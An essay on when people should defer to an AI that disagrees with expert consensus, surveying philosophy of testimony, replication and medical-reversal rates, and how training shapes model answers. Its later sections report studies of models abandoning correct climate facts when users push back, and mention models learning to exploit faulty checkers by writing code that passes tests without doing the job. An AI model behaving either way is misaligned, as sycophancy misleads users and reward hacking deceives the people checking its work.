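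If any of these conditions holds, users should withhold or reconsider deference. The rule is closer to preemption than Lange's description suggests, because when none of the conditions holds, the user adopts the AI's answer and her own reasons have no effect on what she believes. A full total evidence view would have her weigh those reasons every time.

Missing evidence is the easiest condition to address. Art Recognition's model learned from photographs, so a historian who found a bill of sale for the Badminton House picture would have evidence that the model lacked. A chatbot user can supply the missing evidence and ask again, as Lange suggests. But a sycophantic system may change its answer merely to match what she seems to want, so she will learn more if she doesn't reveal which answer she thinks the evidence supports.

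Disagreement from another authority is much harder to deal with, because it arises whenever an AI contradicts an expert consensus. If the experts count as comparably reliable, their disagreement is enough to suspend deference, even if the AI is working in its validated domain, has no known bias and has seen all the evidence. If "comparably reliable" is read loosely, nobody should ever defer to an AI against the experts, but if it is read strictly, their disagreement stops mattering as soon as the AI is slightly more accurate.

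The gap between two overall accuracies doesn't settle which reading applies. If their errors are independent, an AI that is right 60% of the time will be right in about 55% of its disagreements with a consensus that is right 55% of the time. An AI that is right 99% of the time has the same five-point lead over a consensus that is right 94% of the time, but will be right in about 86% of their disagreements. It makes more sense to call two sources comparably reliable when each has a substantial chance of being right if they disagree. Any cutoff is still somewhat arbitrary, but a user who thinks in probabilities doesn't need one, because she can match her confidence in the AI's answer to its chance of being right.

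The AI also has to be compared with the consensus, not with a typical expert. Several independent experts together can outweigh an AI that beats each of them individually, so a study that compares an AI with radiologists one at a time doesn't show that the AI should overrule their shared opinion.

Lange concluded in 2025 that few AI systems would easily qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing reliability checks, and some way for users to notice when one of the four conditions holds. Lange thought that some narrow medical imaging systems came close. Better models meet the accuracy requirement more easily, but someone still has to keep checking their reliability.

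### Whether an AI can be an authority at all

Some philosophers deny that an AI could be an authority. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) describes a common argument that an authority must know or understand more than its audience, and that language models know and understand nothing because they have no beliefs. Rico Hauswald responded in 2025 by revising the definition of authority. On Hauswald's account, deferring to an AI means treating its outputs as indicators of the truth strong enough to justify adopting the answers they suggest. An AI's outputs can be such indicators even if it has no beliefs, provided they are reliably connected with the facts.

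Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this definition reduces authority to mere reliability, because it would make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age. The objection to the definition is good, but someone who wants to know the tree's age should still count the rings.

Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that AI systems lack the intellectual abilities and the connection with understanding that expertise requires. They think a person who uses an AI properly can form a hybrid with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. Their objection doesn't imply that the AI is usually wrong, but it could bear on reliability in unusual cases. Someone who understands why a method works can often tell when it will stop working, and an AI's method may fail on a question where the AI contradicts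 every specialist.

Mizrahi's first argument is that language models are "bullshit machines", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of "bullshit" as speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. If a model's outputs are bullshit, Mizrahi argues, they can't reliably indicate the truth. But that doesn't follow from indifference alone, since a thermometer is also indifferent to the truth, yet it can be reliable. Hauswald's reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective is titled "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, takes the middle position that models can state things without first assessing whether they are true, but needn't if they have suitable guardrails.

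Mizrahi's second argument is that an AI can't take responsibility for its answers, so it doesn't deserve the respect due to an authority. Sparrow et al. (2025) go further in *The Testimony Gap*, arguing that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. This is plausible for a hospital that has to answer to its patients, but less plausible as a rule about belief, because a company's acceptance of liability doesn't by itself make an AI's answer more likely to be true. The company might then test the system more carefully, but that would make the answer more credible only by making the AI more reliable.

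Boisseau (2026) criticizes the analogy between AI and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also argue that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Bell thinks redefining these terms does little to settle practical questions, and would instead treat an AI like a human witness unless a difference between them matters to the question. For example, a user choosing between two AI systems would consider their track records, their possible biases and whether other authorities agree with them, as she would with two doctors.

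Only the objections about reliability bear on whether an AI's dissent is likely to be correct. The others concern what people lose by deferring, which varies with the question. A patient loses little by accepting an AI's warning about her medicines without understanding it, but a student who accepts an answer that way may not learn what the exercise was meant to teach. Many philosophers think morality is more like the student's case, though Worsnip reports that philosophers disagree about whether people should ever defer on purely moral questions, those that remain once all the facts are settled.

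Lange raises another problem, which begins as a loss of understanding and could later affect reliability. If specialists routinely defer to an AI, they may lose the skill to notice its mistakes, and their agreement with it would no longer be independent evidence that it is right.

### Disagreement between equals

An expert who disagrees with an AI faces a different problem from a layperson, because she has assessed the evidence herself. Philosophers have mostly studied this problem in disagreements between *epistemic peers*, people who are equally likely to be right about a question. In an example from David Christensen, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become about as confident in the other's answer as in their own, because neither has a reason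 to think the other made the mistake.

Adam Elga reaches a similar conclusion with a rule that also covers unequal sources. Before thinking about the disputed question, a person should estimate her chance of being right if she and the other party disagreed about it. Once they do disagree, she should be that confident in her answer. For yes-or-no questions, the disagreement formula calculates this probability. An art historian who applied the rule would have to become less sure that the Badminton House picture is a copy if she thought the AI had a good record in such disagreements.

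Thomas Kelly objects that moving towards the other party can make the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose two historians study the same documents, and one gives an attribution an 80% chance of being right while the other gives it 20%. If they count as peers and average their estimates, both end up at 50%, whatever the documents support. Kelly thinks the documents should still count alongside the two opinions. If the documents support 80%, the historian who read them correctly may change her estimate less than the one who misread them.

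Kelly is right that a good argument doesn't become a bad one because somebody disagrees. But the historian who misread the documents also thinks she read them correctly, so she can't use Kelly's view to find out that she is the one who should revise her opinion more. The view is also little help to a layperson who hasn't assessed the documents. Kelly accepts that, as more peers independently reach the same opinion, their agreement can eventually outweigh the original evidence. People who disagree with an AI can therefore appeal to a large consensus on either view, provided the experts didn't all get their opinion from the same source.

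Christensen adds that someone deciding how much weight to give an opposing opinion must not rely on the reasoning behind her own side of the dispute. A historian breaks this rule if he says that the AI must be unreliable because it accepted an obvious copy, since they disagree about whether the picture is a copy. So does an AI enthusiast who says that the historians must be biased because they rejected a genuine Caravaggio. Both can still appeal to how the AI and the historians did on other paintings, or to whether either side stands to make money from the verdict.

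The requirement doesn't force people to take every answer seriously. If a friend calculates that one person's share is more than the whole bill, the others can reject the answer without relying on their own arithmetic, because a share can't exceed the total. An AI's answer might fail in a similar way by contradicting itself or citing a document that doesn't exist. The requirement is harder to apply when the dispute affects nearly everything the two sides would use to judge each other, as Elga thinks can happen with broad moral disagreements.

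### Sources that doubt their own judgement

Deferring to a good source by copying its opinions doesn't work when the source doubts itself, as when an AI gives an answer and adds that it could be a poor judge of the question. Suppose a user wants to adopt the opinions of whichever of two AI systems is more reliable, and system A gives a 70% chance that it is the more reliable one. Under the supposition that A is more reliable, she must be certain that it is, but copying A's opinions would contradict this by making her only 70% sure.

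Kevin Dorst, Ben Levinstein, Bernhard Salow and their co-authors solve this with a principle called *Total Trust*, which requires a person to move toward a source's estimate but not to match it. If she learns only that the source's estimate is at least a certain figure, her own estimate should be at least that figure too. The same goes for "at most".

For example, suppose a collector thinks a picture is equally likely to be genuine or fake. She knows that an AI will give it a 90% chance of being genuine if it is genuine, and a 20% chance if it is fake. The AI remains unsure because it lacks information about how well its estimates separate genuine pictures from fakes. If it reports 90%, she can infer that the picture is genuine, so her estimate should be 100%. If it reports 20%, her estimate should be zero. She never copies the AI's figure, but she satisfies Total Trust because her estimate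 is higher than the AI's when it reports 90% and lower when it reports 20%.

She would also make better decisions with the AI's figures than with her initial 50%. Suppose someone offers her, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the picture is genuine. She would refuse on her own estimate, but with the AI's she would buy the ticket only when the picture was genuine, and make 40 cents. Dorst and colleagues prove that, when there are finitely many possibilities, a person totally trusts a source exactly when, given her own goals, she would be at least as happy to use its probabilities as her own for every decision. Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the source to be at least as accurate as she is on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

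So an AI's self-doubt isn't in itself a reason to ignore its dissent. If it gives a disputed attribution a 70% chance of being correct and says that the historians may be better judges, the 70% may already reflect that doubt. But Total Trust is only a comparison between a source and what a person already believes. The collector may prefer the AI's probabilities to her own guess, but no longer do so once she learns that nearly every Caravaggio specialist disagrees.

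## How often a consensus turns out to be wrong

How seriously to take an AI's dissent depends on how often the people it contradicts are wrong. If an AI answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly and its errors are independent of the experts' errors, it has an 83% chance of being right when it contradicts experts who are right 80% of the time. That chance falls to 2% when the experts are right 99.9% of the time. Accepted claims probably include some at each level of reliability, so a user needs to know which kind the AI has contradicted.

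A claim can belong to several classes with different base rates. Doctors used to put thigh-length compression stockings on stroke patients to prevent blood clots, as national guidelines recommended. In 2009, a trial of about 2,500 patients found clots in 10% of those who got the stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't. Adverse events were more common with the stockings (5% against 1%). *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) lists the stockings among 396 practices that failed in trials, and notes that there had been little research on them in stroke patients.

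An AI that advised against the stockings in 2008 would have contradicted a guideline, and most guideline recommendations survive their next revision. But researchers had hardly tested the stockings on the kind of patients who were receiving them, and recommendations with weak evidence survive less often. The narrower class of weakly supported recommendations was the better guide, and a user could have found out in 2008 that the stockings belonged to it. However, narrower classes contain fewer settled cases from which to estimate how often a consensus is wrong.

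### Single findings

Some of the best-known failure rates are for individual published claims rather than consensuses. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers as part of SCORE, a research programme funded by the US defence agency DARPA. The papers appeared between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields such as economics, education and psychology. The teams tested each claim on newly collected data or on existing data that the original study hadn't used, and other researchers reviewed their plans in advance. The typical replication had more than a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one first reported.

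Of the papers, 49% replicated by the usual criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. For about 10%, the replication found a significant result with an opposing pattern, and for 40% it found no significant effect. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, which means that the share of variation in one variable explained by the other typically fell from about 6% to 1%.

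The success rate depends heavily on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest came from pooling the original and new data and testing whether the combined effect was significant, which favours success because the original result counts towards it. The lowest came from testing whether the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error, so a replication that finds a real but much smaller effect counts as a failure.

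A claim in a single paper may be one that only its authors believe, so we can't conclude that consensuses in these fields are wrong 51% of the time. Other researchers often have doubts already. People SCORE asked to predict which findings would replicate were right more than three-quarters of the time, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

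A failed replication also doesn't show that the original claim was false, because the new study may have missed a real effect, or the effect may occur only in some settings. And a successful replication can repeat a flaw in the original design. The teams tested only positive results, which are more likely to be published when chance has exaggerated them, so the replications were likely to find somewhat smaller effects. They completed replications of only 164 of the 1,500 eligible papers, partly because some studies would have been too expensive or difficult to repeat.

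The figure is still useful for judging an AI that doubts a single finding rather than a consensus. Someone who knew only that the finding came from one of these journals should have given it roughly even odds of replicating. The original data don't always support the original conclusion either. In another part of SCORE, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers. The Center for Open Science reports that 74% of these analyses reached the same conclusion as the paper, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

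The results of a single medical trial can also fail to replicate. *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery* describes a review by Niven and colleagues of 158 intensive-care practices studied in trials published in leading journals. Researchers had tried to reproduce the results for only 66 of these practices, and for 56% of those, the later results were inconsistent with the original.

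### Medical practices

A treatment that doctors already use is closer to a consensus than a single finding is. In *A decade of reversal* (2013), Prasad, Vandross and colleagues read every original article that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) were what they called reversals, meaning the practice was no better than a lesser alternative. Another 138 (38%) supported the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

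Herrera-Perez and colleagues then searched three journals for randomised trials and found 396 reversals, after excluding 19 apparent ones that systematic reviews had refuted. They report this as 13% of all 3,017 trials, but 1,373 of those tested new treatments and so couldn't have reversed an established practice. Reversals make up 24% of the 1,644 trials that tested established practices. For cancer treatments, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%.

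These rates probably overstate how often established medicine is wrong, because researchers tend to test practices they already suspect. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 established practices don't work, and researchers test 60 of those and 90 of the other 900. Then 40% of the tested practices will fail, although only 10% of all the practices don't work. Journals may also inflate the rates by preferring surprising results. And some of the reversed practices may never have had majority support. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if a guideline endorsed it or if they could show that doctors used it outside trials, even if that use wasn't widespread.

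Guidelines avoid some of these problems because they record what a profession officially recommends, whether or not anyone has doubts about it. *Durability of Class I American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association Clinical Practice* (Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues, 2014) followed the strongest recommendations in 11 American heart guidelines to the next version. According to a summary by the American College of Cardiology (2014), committees kept 80% of the 619 recommendations, dropped 10.8% without a replacement, and downgraded or reversed 9.2%. Only 0.3%, or two recommendations, were reversed outright, according to Medical Xpress (2014).

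*Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Gholami, Khan and colleagues, 2021) found 11 reversals in guidelines on 129 topics published over 30 years. It counted a change as a reversal only if the society that issued the guideline came to advise against the practice without recommending a replacement, so the count excludes cases in which a better treatment replaced a worse one.

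The guideline figures probably undercount mistaken recommendations, because a committee can repeat one for decades if nobody runs the trial that would expose the mistake.

| What researchers examined | Result | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| 164 social-science papers (Tyner and colleagues) | 51% did not replicate | How often a single finding fails to reappear in other data |
| 66 intensive-care practices (Niven and colleagues) | 56% had inconsistent results | How often later studies disagree with the original trial |
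| 363 articles on established practices (Prasad and colleagues) | 40% were reversals | How often a practice fails when researchers choose to test it |
| 1,644 trials of established practices (Herrera-Perez and colleagues) | 24% were reversals | The same, in randomised trials from three journals |
| 495 trials of established cancer practices (*The frequency of medical reversals*) | 13% were reversals | The same, in cancer journals |
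| 619 strong heart recommendations (Neuman and colleagues) | 0.3% reversed, 8.9% downgraded | How often committees change official advice at the next revision |
| 129 gastroenterology guideline topics (Gholami and colleagues) | 8% had at least one reversal | How often a society comes to advise against its own earlier advice |

For a practice that researchers already doubt enough to test, 13% to 40% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that the consensus behind it is wrong. The chance should be lower for a strong recommendation that nobody is questioning, but the studies don't show how much lower, and none of their figures is the probability that a medical consensus is wrong.

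### Discarded theories

Scientific theories have a worse reputation. In 1981, the philosopher Larry Laudan listed successful theories that scientists later abandoned. One explained heat as a fluid called caloric, and another held that light travels through an invisible ether. Both helped scientists explain what they observed, but neither caloric nor the ether exists. Laudan concluded that a theory's success does not guarantee that the things it describes are real. Others have inferred that today's successful theories will probably be discarded too, an argument called the *pessimistic induction*. Alai's *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science* describes and rejects an extreme version, which holds that none of our current theories is true.

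If the pessimistic induction worked, it would only slightly support an AI's claim against a scientific consensus. It would show that the accepted theory is probably false in some respect, but not that the AI's alternative is true.

Moti Mizrahi argues that Laudan's list of failed theories isn't a fair sample, so it can't show how common failure is. Mizrahi drew a random sample of theories from a reference work and found that scientists still accepted most of them. But a modern reference work is likely to leave out many forgotten theories, so this sample may be biased the other way. Nobody has a complete list of past theories to sample from, and it isn't clear how to count them, since Newton's physics could be one theory or dozens.

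Ludwig Fahrbach replies that science has grown so fast that most scientific work is recent. If the number of papers published each year doubles every 20 years, seven-eighths of all papers date from the last 60 years. Most of Laudan's examples are much older, and Fahrbach argues that the best theories have been stable throughout the period in which scientists did most of their work.

This is a good reason not to treat the eighteenth century as typical, but the volume of work is an imperfect measure of how thoroughly scientists have tested a theory, because thousands of papers can take a theory for granted without testing it. Kyle Stanford objects that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the alternative that later replaced their theory, an objection Alai also discusses. More papers make this failure less likely only if some of the scientists writing them are looking for alternatives.

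Alai defends the link between success and truth by pointing to risky predictions. In the nineteenth century, astronomers used Newton's theory of gravity to predict the position of an unknown planet, and they found Neptune within about one degree of it. A random guess would come that close only about once in 180 attempts. Alai infers that the parts of the theory needed for the prediction had only a 1 in 180 chance of being false. That doesn't follow, because the chance that a theory is false after a successful prediction depends on how plausible the theory was beforehand, as well as on how likely a false theory was to make that prediction.

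Newton's theory eventually gave way to Einstein's, and Alai accepts that a successful prediction may show only that a theory is partly true. But a partly true theory can be good enough for making predictions. An AI that rejected Newton's account of gravity in 1846 would have been right about the theory, but it would have been wrong if it had therefore told astronomers not to look for Neptune where they did. So the fact that scientists discard theories is a weak reason to doubt the specific predictions and observations that most people rely on.

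### Claims that scientists call facts

Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, argues in *What is future-proof science?* (2022) that a claim will last as long as science does if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it a scientific fact, and if their community is large, international and diverse. He says that no claim meeting these conditions has ever been overturned.

Vickers's examples are narrower than the theories on Laudan's list. They include the claims that smoking causes cancer and that humans evolved from apes that lived several million years ago. In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, a reply to critics, Vickers points out that scientists could revise their account of how smoking causes cancer without giving up the claim that it does. So even if Vickers is right, an AI could still correct most of the details.

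Relativity and quantum theory overturned claims that nineteenth-century physicists were confident of. Vickers doesn't count this as a counterexample, because those physicists were nearly all wealthy white men from a few Western countries, so their community wasn't diverse enough. He argues that the old view that continents don't move never met the conditions either, since scientists in some countries were much more open to continental drift than those in others. The exponential time hypothesis isn't a counterexample, because its supporters called it a hypothesis and Ryan Williams openly doubted it.

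The reply about continental drift is convincing, but the one about physics is less so. Vickers doesn't say exactly how diverse a community has to be, and we already know that the physicists were wrong. He argues that he can make the conditions as strict as he likes, because he claims only that meeting them is enough for a claim to last, and other claims may last too. This is logically correct, but stricter conditions also leave less evidence. If hardly any scientific community was diverse enough before the middle of the twentieth century, the perfect record covers only a few decades, and some past errors took longer than that to find.

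We also don't know how many claims have met the conditions. Vickers's book gives 30 examples. Even if each had an independent 9.5% chance of being overturned, there would be a 5% chance that all 30 survived. If 3,000 independent claims had all survived, the same reasoning would rule out a failure rate much above 0.1%. Thousands of claims probably do meet the conditions, but nobody has listed them and checked. A false claim also counts as a success until somebody discovers the error.

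Measuring agreement is difficult too. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries whether science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 6,807 who replied, 93.2% agreed, so one of the least controversial claims in medicine fell short of a 95% threshold. It would have passed if the researchers had stopped halfway through the survey, when agreement stood at 95.2%. Including scientists from other fields doesn't explain the shortfall, because 93.5% of the physicists agreed.

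The wording made a much larger difference. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution, only 78% agreed. When the researchers later surveyed its scientists again, using a Spanish statement that scientific evidence shows that a virus causes COVID-19, more than 99% of the 143 who replied agreed. Vickers and colleagues suggest counting a result close to the original 93% on a similarly worded question as a solid consensus.

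The 95% figure is therefore better read as a description of very strong agreement than as a cutoff for survey results. Vickers also suggests a simpler check, whether specialists still debate the claim at their conferences. If they don't, and they state it without hedging, the chance they are wrong is probably well below 1%. Even an AI that is right 95% of the time would then be much more likely to be wrong than the scientists.

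### Forecasts

Forecasters can agree about the future before anyone can know whether they are right. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most groups had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders expected slightly too much.

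Some of the errors were large. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most about AI progress, predicted a top score of 32% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, but the best score in September was 94%.

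This is not a general failure rate for forecasts, because the questions covered one subject over one short period. If AI improves faster than people expect, forecasts of its revenue and its test scores will both tend to be too low, so dozens of missed forecasts can reflect a single mistake. The misses do show that several groups can agree and all be wrong in the same direction.

The company leaders' results also show why it is risky to dismiss a source just because it has an interest in the answer. The leaders had obvious reasons to predict rapid progress, but they were closer to the truth than the superforecasters, who had less to gain. The leaders may also have known things that outsiders didn't.

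### Popular belief

Popular beliefs often differ from expert ones, but the size of the gap depends on the question asked. *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026), from the National Center for Science Education, reports that 48% of Americans said the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, while almost all climate scientists think so. A survey by two American universities a few weeks earlier put the public figure at 59%, according to the same organisation's *Climate Change in the American Mind*. The university survey asked people to assume that warming was happening before choosing a cause, which may explain some of the difference between the two surveys.

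Many people also don't know what the experts think. In the university survey, only 58% said that most scientists think global warming is happening, and 20% thought that scientists disagreed a lot about it. So when an AI says that humans are causing most of the warming, some people may think it is taking sides in an expert dispute, when it is reporting what almost all the experts say.

These surveys don't show how often a popular consensus is wrong. Neither 48% nor 59% is a large majority, and the people who disagreed with the scientists gave several different answers. Pollsters also tend to ask about subjects on which they expect the public to be mistaken or divided, and seldom about the many ordinary facts that nearly everyone gets right. When the public and the experts disagree on a factual question the experts have studied, the experts are usually the better guide. If they haven't studied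 it, a popular consensus may rest on people's own experience, as when most residents of a street say it floods, and an AI should need good evidence to overrule them.

### Grading a particular consensus

A user can often improve on the base rate by finding out why the experts agree. Heart guidelines, for example, grade the evidence for each recommendation. In Neuman and colleagues' study, committees kept 90.5% of the strong recommendations that rested on several randomised trials, 81.0% of those that rested on one trial or on observational data, and 73.7% of those that rested on expert opinion. An AI that contradicts a guideline is therefore more likely to be right if the recommendation rests on opinion, and many recommendations do. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* found that, across 76 more recent heart guidelines, 46% of recommendations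 had the lowest level of evidence and only 14% had the highest.

Agreement is stronger evidence when experts have reached it independently. Committees in different countries can appear to confirm each other when they have all relied on the same faulty trials. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* found 68 systematic reviews whose results changed substantially when retracted trials were removed, and 157 clinical guidelines that drew on those reviews. If five guidelines agree because they all cite the same review, their agreement is little stronger as evidence than a single guideline. A user or an AI can check for this by tracing the citations back to the original data.

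Diversity helps when it brings in people with different training, methods or assumptions. Vickers and colleagues give the example of continental drift, which scientists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss from the 1930s to the 1950s, while those in South Africa were more open to it. Someone who consulted only American geologists would have overestimated the strength of the consensus. But people of many nationalities can all have learned from the same textbooks, so a list of countries doesn't show how many ways of thinking are represented.

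Incentives affect which errors people look for. Industry was the sole funder of only 9% of the studies in Herrera-Perez and colleagues' list of reversals, while it funded between 35% and 49% of the trials on a large public register from 2006 to 2014. The figures cover different kinds of trial, but they fit the suspicion that companies seldom pay to find out whether a treatment doctors already use is worthless. A lack of contrary evidence isn't very reassuring if everyone who can afford to test a claim would lose money by refuting it, though it is more so if rivals would profit from finding a mistake.

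The risk of dissenting matters for a similar reason. Vickers argues that science rewards criticism, so if there were good reasons to doubt a claim, more than 5% of scientists would say so. Alai objects that scientists can also agree because of pressure to conform or because others have already accepted the claim, and notes that Vickers grants such pressures may be stronger now than in the 1960s. The risk varies by field, from those where a successful challenge makes a scientist's career to those where even raising the question can end it.

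Suppose that, in a field where people speak freely, 2% of experts would reject a claim if it were true and 30% would reject it if it were false. If only 2% reject it, that is strong evidence that it is true. Now suppose that dissent is so risky that only 1% would publicly reject a true claim and 3% a false one. Almost everyone would appear to agree either way, so a 98% consensus would be very little evidence that the claim is true.

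An anonymous survey can help tell these situations apart, especially if the result is very different from what the same experts say in public. Vickers and colleagues kept individual answers anonymous and deleted the records of who had taken part once the survey closed. Even with anonymity, people with unpopular views may not reply. In that survey, scientists who answered in the second half, after a reminder, were less likely to agree than those who answered in the first.

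## Why an AI's answer differs from what people believe

An AI that contradicts a consensus may have noticed something the experts missed. It may also be repeating a fringe website, following its developer's instructions or agreeing with the person who asked. The answer can look the same in every case, so users need to know what could have caused it. A cause counts in the AI's favour only if it makes the AI disagree more often when the consensus is wrong than when the consensus is right.

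### Learning to predict text

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. It learns what people tend to write, so on most subjects its answers lean towards what most writers believe. This influence is about as reliable as those writers' beliefs.

The people who write about a subject aren't a representative sample of those who know about it. Believers in an obscure remedy may write far more about it than doctors, who mostly ignore it, and a model can pick up the believers' view without weighing any evidence. The phrasing of a question also affects the answer, because the model predicts text that fits what came before. A question about children going wild after eating birthday cake may get an answer like one a parent would write, even if a question about controlled trials of sugar would get one closer to what researchers write.

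Learning to predict text can also lead a model to conclusions that no single writer holds, if it learns a pattern spread across thousands of documents. This may be why two fine-tuned models beat a majority of 48 experts at judging management pitches. When a model disagrees with people for this reason, its answer would tend to be right, but a user can't easily tell such an answer apart from the obscure remedy.

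An AI's answer depends on the text it learned from, so it can change with the language of the question. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London (UCL) published *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report that tested 33 models on climate questions. Five of them answered in 13 languages, according to Heath's *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (2026). IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* reports average accuracy of 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. On nearly half of the questions, the same model's answer depended on the language, according to the Russian article *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026). The evidence about the climate is the same in every language, so it can't explain these differences. When an AI contradicts climate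 scientists in Swahili but not in English, the most likely explanation is that it had less Swahili text to learn from.

Models can also tend to accept whatever statement they are asked about. In *Unstable Intelligence* (2025), Cicek, Ulu and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from business research papers was true or false. They asked each question ten times in identical words, first with GPT-3.5 in 2024 and then with GPT-5 mini in 2025. GPT-5 mini's answers matched the papers' findings 80% of the time overall, but only 16.4% of the time when the papers' own data hadn't supported the hypothesis. Both models are now old, and GPT-5 mini was a small model even in 2025.

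The 80% is not much better than the score of a program that answered "true" every time. That program would have scored at least 76%, because the two figures are consistent only if the papers supported at least that share of the hypotheses. Cicek and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT is strongly predisposed to confirm the statements it is given. They may be right, but ChatGPT may instead have learned that published hypotheses are usually supported, since researchers propose hypotheses that seem plausible and journals mostly publish the ones that worked. A model that had learned this would also say "true" nearly every time. Asking about the opposite of each hypothesis would help separate the two explanations, because a model that merely agrees would accept both versions.

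### Training on people's ratings

A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on people's judgements. Raters compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, moves the model's answers towards what the raters believe, which may be the expert view or a popular misconception, depending on the raters' expertise.

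Training also rewards agreement with the user, so an answer can shift toward whatever the user believes. *Not One Belief* (2026) summarises earlier research that found sycophancy across widely used assistants and traced it partly to raters, who tended to prefer answers that agreed with them. Another study it describes found that asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy. In medicine, research cited in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that some models went along with false information in up to 100% of cases when users insisted on it.

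The UNESCO–UCL report measured the same tendency in 15 newer models. They answered neutral questions about climate science correctly about 90% of the time. They also assessed common misconceptions, such as the claim that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change. Their accuracy didn't change when the questioner only claimed to be a climate scientist, a policy adviser or a climate sceptic. But when the questioner then disputed their correct answers over several rounds and offered counterarguments, accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, and all 15 models ended up endorsing some false claims.

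*AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that about eight in ten of the models' concessions came at the user's first objection, which could be as mild as "I don't think that's right". If the models abandoned about a third of their answers in total, then the first objection overturned roughly a quarter of all answers. Some press coverage reported a much worse result. Hindustan Times, for example, wrote that models moved away from correct facts eight times out of ten when users mildly disagreed.

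A quarter is still a high rate for an objection that gives no reasons. Someone who argues with a chatbot until it says climate scientists are wrong has learned almost nothing about the climate, because arguing often gets a chatbot to say this even when the scientists are right.

A model that changes its answer when a user disagrees isn't always being sycophantic. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) examines how far models' conformity depends on their own uncertainty, and criticises earlier work for treating every change of answer as sycophancy. A model that was only 55% sure of an answer would be right to reconsider when a user who might know more disagreed. Uncertainty could explain some of the changes on harder questions, but it can't excuse a model that drops a well-established fact. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) distinguishes a model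 that adopts the user's mistake from one that only becomes unsure.

Comparing one study's figures with another's is also risky, because a model could do well on one test and badly on another. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) shows how much the tests vary. In some, the user asks only whether the model is sure. In others, the researchers describe the user's opinions before asking the question, or insert a wrong answer into the conversation as if the model had already given it.

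### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers also train models on problems where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and coding. The model makes many attempts, and the developer reinforces whatever led to the correct ones. The reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer, so if the usual approach to a problem is wrong, the model earns more reward by departing from it. Of all the influences on an AI's answer, this training is the most likely to lead it to disagree with people and be right.

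Its main limitation is that most contested questions have no such program. A checker can also be faulty, and the model may then learn to exploit the fault, for example by writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. If the checker compares the model's answers with experts' answer key, the training pulls the model back towards the experts' answers, including the mistaken ones.

These limits could matter in climate policy. The UNESCO–UCL researchers wrote 656 questions about the effects of policies and took the correct answers from En-ROADS, a climate simulation. Models did fairly well on questions about one policy. TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* reports that they were right 33.8% of the time on questions about the combined effect of two policies, where guessing would have scored 33.3%. A developer could probably raise that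 score by training a model against En-ROADS, but the model would then be good at predicting what En-ROADS calculates, which is only as accurate as the simulation's assumptions.

### Looking things up

Many AI systems search the web or read documents before they answer, so they can be right to disagree with a consensus when the evidence has changed. A model that finished training in the summer of 2026 would still describe the exponential time hypothesis as widely believed, but if it can search, it should find the October refutation and say the hypothesis is false.

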